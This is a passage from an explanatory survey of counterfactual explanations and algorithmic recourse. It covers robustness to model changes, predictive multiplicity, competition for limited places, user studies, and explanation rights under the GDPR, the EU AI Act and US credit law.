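The last column gives each method's successes as a share of all inputs, so failures on the first network also lower the score. Of the counterfactuals that worked on the first network, 57% of PROBE's and 76% of ROAR's survived. PROBE's low figure is not very surprising, since it protects against a different problem. Only 46% of APAS's survived, even though it is designed for changes to the model. On linear models, at least 98% survived for most of the methods.

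LARR's perfect score may not carry over to other data. In the main benchmark, it found valid counterfactuals for 78% of inputs on the Credit network, 72% on Adult and none on COMPAS.

Some of these methods also produce recommendations that nobody could follow. ROAR and RBR changed every column on both models in all three of those datasets (7 on COMPAS, 20 on Credit and 51 on Adult). The columns appear to include race, sex and age group, which were set as immutable in the benchmark. On the Adult network, RBR's average total distance was 0.25, whereas a full switch between categories has a distance of 1.41. Most of its changes must therefore be fractional, such as making someone 3% married. Rounding would remove those changes and might also reverse the approval.

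### Equally accurate models that disagree

A lender may have several models with almost the same accuracy and no strong reason to prefer one. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose a second model approves an application when salary plus four times the balance reaches $200,000. If the applicant adds $5,000 to the balance, the total is 75,000 + 4 × 30,000 = 195,000, and the second model rejects the application. Adding $6,250 instead would satisfy both models.

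Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared nearest counterfactuals with ones that stay close to the data. Those close to the data were farther from the input but more often stayed valid under a different model. This is a practical reason to prefer plausible counterfactuals, apart from their realism. They also derive an upper bound on the distance needed to satisfy two models. The bound depends on how differently the models treat the people they refuse, so one change may not work for both models even if their overall accuracy is similar.

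They also argue that, with a perfect generative model, staying within the data less than doubles the distance, but that can't be true of every classifier. In the three-tree model, the applicant's pocket was 0.48 away under the MAD-weighted L1 distance, and the raise that took her outside it was 1.25 away, 2.6 times as far.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for one action that a whole list of models will accept, within a budget for the distance. The algorithm, ORPM, works like this:

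1. Give every model the same weight.
2. Find the point within the budget that has the lowest weighted average loss.
3. Increase the weights of the models that are least favourable to this point.
4. Repeat, usually for 200 rounds.

For linear models, the average of these points approaches the best solution to the worst-case problem. Neural networks and trees have no such guarantee for a single point.

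On German Credit with 24 linear models and a budget of 2, an average of 92.5% of people had an action that worked for a given model. For 64.4% of people, every model had a successful action, though the action could differ between models. A single action worked for all 24 models for 57.2% of people, and ORPM found one for 57.1%. Raising the budget to 5 increased ORPM's success to 99.7%, so the difficulty on this dataset was mainly the limit on distance.

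A point that satisfies every model on the list can still fail on others. Jabbari compared ORPM with a search for the nearest point that 12 neural networks all accept. On COMPAS, with a budget of 3, both succeeded for 92% of people. When Jabbari trained 50 more networks and required all of them to accept the same points, ORPM still succeeded for 90% and the nearest-point search for nobody. The nearest point that satisfies every network on the list is on the boundary of at least one of them, so it has no margin for new ones.

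ORPM can fail in the same way. For linear models on Give Me Some Credit, its counterfactuals satisfied all 24 models on the list for every person, but never satisfied all 50 new models. ElliCE accounts for a continuous range of similar models instead of a list, and its counterfactuals satisfied all the new models for 99% of people.

### Competing for a fixed number of places

An applicant can follow the advice and still be rejected, even if the model never changes. When a university or a lender has a fixed number of places, the threshold depends on how everyone else scores, so it can rise if other applicants improve. König and colleagues studied a different problem, in which advice changes the next model through its training data.

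Suppose a lender can make 40 loans and has 100 applicants. It tells the 60 it refuses how to reach the 40th-highest score, and 30 of them reach exactly that score. The 39 people above that score keep their loans, and 31 now tie for the last one.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, models this by keeping the scoring formula fixed and recalculating the threshold after people have acted, so that the same share gets in. Each person has a limited budget for changes. Jabbari's algorithm decides who should receive advice and what score each should aim for, by minimising

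average cost − λ × share of refused people who now get in

Both quantities cover everyone the lender refused, including people who get no advice or act in vain.

In tests on four real and two synthetic datasets, following advice to reach the old threshold required effort but barely improved people's chances over doing nothing. Higher targets worked better. On census income data with 40% of people accepted, raising the budget for personal targets from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of refused people who were later accepted from 9.6% to 51.4%, while average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same higher target achieved about the same success with an average effort of 0.61.

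Those gains come at other people's expense. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 places, so 60 are refused. If 51.4% of those 60, about 31 people, then get in, only 9 places are left for the 40 who would originally have got in. Jabbari assumes that those 40 do nothing to defend their places, and their losses aren't included in the objective. A university that gave such advice would mostly be replacing one set of students with another, which is worthwhile only if the newcomers have really become better qualified.

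Advising fewer people can avoid wasted effort. On one synthetic dataset, extending the advice to everyone who could reach their target raised the average effort from 0.148 to 0.223, but the share who were selected rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Choosing whom to advise can also be unfair. On the Adult dataset, the algorithm advised 84% of the eligible men and 67% of the eligible women, and the chances of being selected rose by 23 percentage points for the men and 11 for the women.

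## Studies with people, and what the law requires

The simulated applicants in the retraining and competition experiments follow advice whenever they can, but real people may misread a counterfactual, doubt it or decide that following it is too much trouble.

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods and reports in its abstract that only 21% had been tested on users. The true share is probably 25%, because the text counts 25 such papers, which is 21% of the 117 papers in the whole survey. Only seven of the 100 papers compared one method with another. Most of the user tests found counterfactuals helpful, but often only in comparison with no explanation.

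The survey also casts doubt on the usual preference for sparsity. In a series of studies at the University of Ulm, people rated explanations that changed two or three features much higher than those that changed one.

Even when a paper includes a test with people, the test can be very small. For *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), three undergraduate research assistants played users whose preferences the researchers had assigned. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) explains that better tests are hard to run because they need a realistic situation in which someone feels unfairly treated by a decision about her own life. The larger experiments have instead used games, imagined loans and invented students.

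### Learning from the nearest counterfactual

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether plausible counterfactuals help people learn how a model works. They expected these to help more than the nearest counterfactuals.

Players of an online game fed a pack of aliens, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants in each of 12 rounds. A decision tree then predicted how much the pack would grow or shrink. Only three of the plants affected the result. After every second round, the game showed players which choices would have given a better result. Half of them saw the nearest counterfactual, and the rest saw one taken from the training data, as FACE's counterfactuals are.

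After excluding careless players, Kuhl and colleagues analysed 74 of the 100. Contrary to their prediction, the players who saw the nearest counterfactuals had much larger packs by the last round. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations, where 0.8 usually counts as large. In round 11 it was 0.69, with a p-value of 0.012, but that p-value doesn't seem to be corrected for comparing the groups in 12 rounds. With the correction it would be about 0.14, so the groups clearly differed only in the last round. Averaged over the whole game, they didn't differ significantly. Each round multiplies the pack's size by a growth factor, so a few better choices can produce a large gap by the end.

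The players with larger packs were no better at naming the plants that mattered, and they didn't rate the explanations as more helpful. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that realism doesn't help people who don't know what aliens normally eat, while a nearer counterfactual gives them a smaller difference to understand. By that reasoning, a doctor or a loan officer, who knows what real cases look like, might benefit more from plausible counterfactuals. The game is also better evidence about understanding than about recourse, because players could make any change with a few clicks.

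### Would people follow the advice?

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, asked 362 Japanese workers to imagine applying for a car loan worth a third of their annual income, which all of them were interested in getting. They submitted a profile of 16 features, such as education, job position and working hours, and about two weeks later were told that an AI system had refused them. In fact, everyone was refused under a hidden rule that rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income.

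Each person then received five suggestions drawn from the profiles of people who earned at least a third more. One suggestion changed the fewest features, one had the smallest L1 distance and three were random. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each suggestion was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out.

Distance made no significant difference to whether people accepted the explanation. People were most willing to act on the nearest suggestions, and their willingness fell as the distance grew, then levelled off. The usual assumption that people prefer smaller changes therefore held only at short distances.

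Some participants found small changes hard to believe. One, who was advised to go from junior college to university, wrote "That's it?" and rated the explanation low. Another saw a profile that differed in ten features, including a doctorate and two side jobs, and accepted it because "I realize how much I'm not enough".

The study's design makes both reactions harder to interpret. The hidden rule depended only on income and the size of the loan, and the profiles left income out, so none of the suggested changes would have been enough on its own. People who doubted that a small change to their profile would get them a loan were therefore right, and the participant who felt inadequate was blaming features that had played no part in the refusal. Budde and colleagues warn that advice in real recourse can similarly make obstacles in society look like personal failings.

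The willingness ratings also measure only intentions, and it is easy to say that one would take a second job to get a hypothetical loan.

### Counterfactuals compared with reason codes

Lenders already have a simpler kind of explanation, reason codes, which list the features that counted most in a decision but not how much any of them would have to change. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) compared reason codes with counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*.

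In the main experiment, 100 people acted as career counsellors for fictional students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's résumé rated four skills from zero to five stars, and a hidden logistic regression made the decision. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star. They had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay the rent.

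The counterfactual was the nearest résumé that the model would accept. Upadhyay and colleagues liken their search to Growing Spheres, but theirs checked all 1,296 possible résumés, so it always found the nearest. The reason codes listed the three most important skills in order. Neither explanation took the timetable into account. The courses in the counterfactual took two semesters in some tasks and three in others, even though a different choice of courses would have taken two.

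| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed, timetable suits the counterfactual | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed, timetable conflicts with it | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred it | 74% | 26% |

Successful plans took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about nine in ten took three. With reason codes, about half did. Most participants copied the counterfactual exactly, even when that delayed the student. The loan applicant whose employer has frozen salaries would have a similar problem if the lender told her only about the $25,000 raise, whereas a list of reason codes would at least have included her savings.

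In a third experiment, participants saw two counterfactuals at once. More of their students were admitted than with reason codes, but the plans were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the advice. This gives some support to the idea behind DiCE, and Upadhyay and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals if an institution uses them at all. In their second experiment, adding the size of each feature's influence to the explanation did not improve on plain reason codes.

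The researchers designed the conflicting timetables so that only one of the seven successful combinations of courses fitted into two semesters. The experiment therefore shows that a counterfactual can lead people away from a better option, but not how often this happens. The hidden model also suited reason codes, because an ordered list of skills reveals a lot about a linear model with four features. It would reveal much less about a network in which the effect of one feature depends on the others. The participants were also advising someone else, so they never had to take a course themselves.

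### Do benchmark scores match people's ratings?

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals from models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how overweight a person was and whether someone had heart disease. Each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and overall satisfaction. The researchers averaged these into one quality score and compared it with seven standard measures, including sparsity, proximity and distance to the training data.

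Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one of the seven measures, the trust score, correlated significantly with the quality score. The trust score measures how much closer a counterfactual is to training cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation with the quality score was 0.31, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The correlations for the other six measures were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

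Combining the measures hardly helped. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with several prediction methods, and most of the resulting models predicted the ratings of new counterfactuals worse than guessing the average rating.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for the mushroom dataset but more comprehensive explanations for the obesity dataset. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a lower number meant a better rating, and they don't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, both preferences were the opposite of what they report, and people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with a higher trust score.

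The finding that most measures are poor substitutes for people's opinions doesn't depend on this. But each dataset had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so weaker links may exist. All the counterfactuals came from one generator, which was not Wachter's method, DiCE or Growing Spheres. Participants rated explanations of cases that weren't their own, and nobody asked them whether they could make the changes.

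### Asking people which features are hard to change

If distance is a poor measure of effort, researchers can ask people about effort directly. In *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024), people see two features at a time and say which is easier to change. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning such comparisons into a ranking, then gives each feature i a strength β_i:

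chance that people call i easier to change than j = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

The cost of changing a feature is the negative of its strength. If 80 out of 100 people say that saving more is easier than earning more, the strength of balance exceeds that of salary by log(80/20) = 1.39, so the cost of changing salary is 1.39 higher. This cost depends on which feature changes but not by how much, so a $1,000 raise has the same cost as a $25,000 one, even though the smaller raise is easier to get.

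*An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira et al., 2026) compares the cost functions in current use. According to the paper, nobody had seriously benchmarked them before, either computationally or with people. The researchers checked whether each function meets four minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only when large language models supplied additional comparisons in place of human raters.

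Just 20 features make 190 pairs to compare, which explains the need for extra comparisons. But a language model's answers are guesses about what people find hard, and a cost function can meet every formal requirement of a distance without predicting what anyone would do. A single set of costs also hides differences between people, which Tominaga and colleagues found important in their participants' ratings.

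### Wachter and colleagues' argument from the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's data protection law. When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it gave no legally binding right. Even if it did, they argued, the right would cover only unfavourable decisions that were fully automated and had legal or similarly serious effects.

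They saw two further obstacles to revealing how a model works internally. Complex models are hard to explain, and the explanation might mean little to the person who receives it. Companies also have reasons to keep their models private, such as protecting trade secrets and other people's data, or preventing applicants from gaming the system.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that a person can understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time without knowing the model's internal logic. A counterfactual gives her facts she can use for this, and the company doesn't have to disclose its model.

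Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR offers little support for any of the three aims, and they did not claim that it requires counterfactuals. They proposed that institutions go further than the law and give people counterfactuals for favourable as well as unfavourable decisions, including decisions that a human had helped to make.

### What the law requires now

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since removed much of the first obstacle with its February 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data.

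Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. The court suggested that a company could comply by telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. This is only one way to comply, and the court left it to the Austrian court to decide whether it would be enough in that case. The judgment doesn't require the nearest counterfactual or one that the person can act on. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

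Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals or advice on how to get a different decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems.

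In the United States, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the decision or tell her that she can ask for them. According to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. The loan applicant's letter could therefore say that her income was insufficient for the amount she requested, without mentioning the missing $25,000.

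This form of explanation also has a clear record of use. Upadhyay and colleagues note that institutions widely use versions of reason codes in credit scoring. None of the four experiments with counterfactuals involved a real decision by a lender or public body. The closest evidence Upadhyay and colleagues cite is a small study of judges who assess defendants before trial. The judges at first misunderstood the counterfactuals, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise.

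### Who chooses what the applicant hears

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that counterfactuals and the principal reasons required in the United States both mention some features and leave out others. The institution decides which, and this gives it unchecked power over the applicant.

The lender in the loan example could truthfully tell the applicant about either the raise or the savings. If it makes money from deposits, it has a reason to choose the savings, even if a raise would be easier for her. It could do this by choosing a distance measure that favors the savings, since none of the legal rules above prescribes which measure to use.

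Showing her both options would reduce this power but reveal more of the model. If she knows that $25,000 of salary or $5,000 of savings would be enough, and that the model is linear, she can work out the lender's whole rule, in which each dollar of savings counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden.

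In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue against demanding actionable explanations because this can lead to a problematic practice they call explanation hacking, which undermines the ethical case for recourse. One example is a search for counterfactuals that leaves out race, which deprives the applicant of evidence of discrimination.

Information can also get lost when software rewrites counterfactuals for the public. In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, Fredes and Vitrià (2024) had the language model GPT-4o turn sets of counterfactuals from DiCE into plain advice. They checked the explanations by having GPT-4o build a new counterfactual from its own explanation, and left tests with people to later work.

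In their printed example, a classifier predicts that a married blue-collar worker will earn $50,000 or less. GPT-4o wrote that divorce could lead to a higher income even in the same occupation, although that counterfactual also changed his occupation to a professional one. Another counterfactual changed his gender to female and kept his education, marital status, occupation and working hours the same. GPT-4o's list of the most important reasons included education, marital status, type of employer, occupation and working hours, but not gender.
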